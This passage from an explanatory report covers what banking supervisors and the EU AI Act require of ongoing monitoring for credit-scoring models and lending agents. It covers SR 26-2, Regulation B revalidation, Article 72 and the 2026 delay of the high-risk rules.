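The first of these takes the most time and probably suits large limits best. The third depends on the triggers, because the officer will never see a change that the triggers miss, so a random sample of the automatically approved cases should still go to a person. An extra click may not make officers more careful, so the lender can try each approach with half its officers and compare their catch rates with those of the other half.

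### What supervisors require of monitoring

American banks followed SR 11-7, a 2011 guidance letter on model risk, until 17 April 2026, when the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also rescinded a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

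The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model performs as expected, given possible changes in, for example, products, clients or market conditions. It also suggests procedures for responding to problems after a model is in use. The frequency and scope of monitoring depend on the model, its importance and the availability of new data. The guidance describes several kinds of test and refers to each bank's own performance thresholds, but prescribes no particular test, threshold or maximum detection delay. It is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. A bank won't face supervisory criticism simply for departing from it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

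The guidance covers statistical models and conventional machine learning, but excludes simple rule-based processes and generative and agentic AI. At a large American bank, it would apply to the model that scored the bakery, but not to the 30% rule or the agent that raises the limit. The agencies still expect banks to determine controls for the excluded tools through their general risk management. They also plan to request information on AI models, including agents, according to the consultancy KPMG (2026).

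Regulation B also focuses on the model instead of individual clients. It requires periodic revalidation of scoring systems that use a borrower's age, but sets no interval. The CFPB commentary suggests checking that such a system still predicts risk by comparing delinquency rates across score bands or by analysing population stability. Only the comparison of delinquency rates can reveal pure concept drift.

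Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed, so a bank that builds its own scoring model has this duty. High-risk uses include credit scoring of individuals and some insurance decisions about them, but not loans to companies.

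In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the main high-risk rules for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the monitoring article as applying from August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk start later, so the article probably has no practical effect on lenders until December 2027.

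A system already on the market by then is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. A lender could therefore avoid the monitoring duty by leaving an old scoring model untouched, even though such a model is especially likely to go out of date. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The amendment also gave providers more freedom in how they monitor. The original Act required the European Commission to set a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, according to the text on Springlex. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

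These rules contain little that is specific to agents. The European Union amendment lists agentic AI among the technology codes that testing bodies use when they apply for official designation, but that listing gives lenders no guidance on monitoring an agent. In Britain, the rules on automated decisions apply to an agent that cuts an individual's credit without meaningful human involvement. They let that person contest the cut but set no deadline for new facts about a client to reach the agent.
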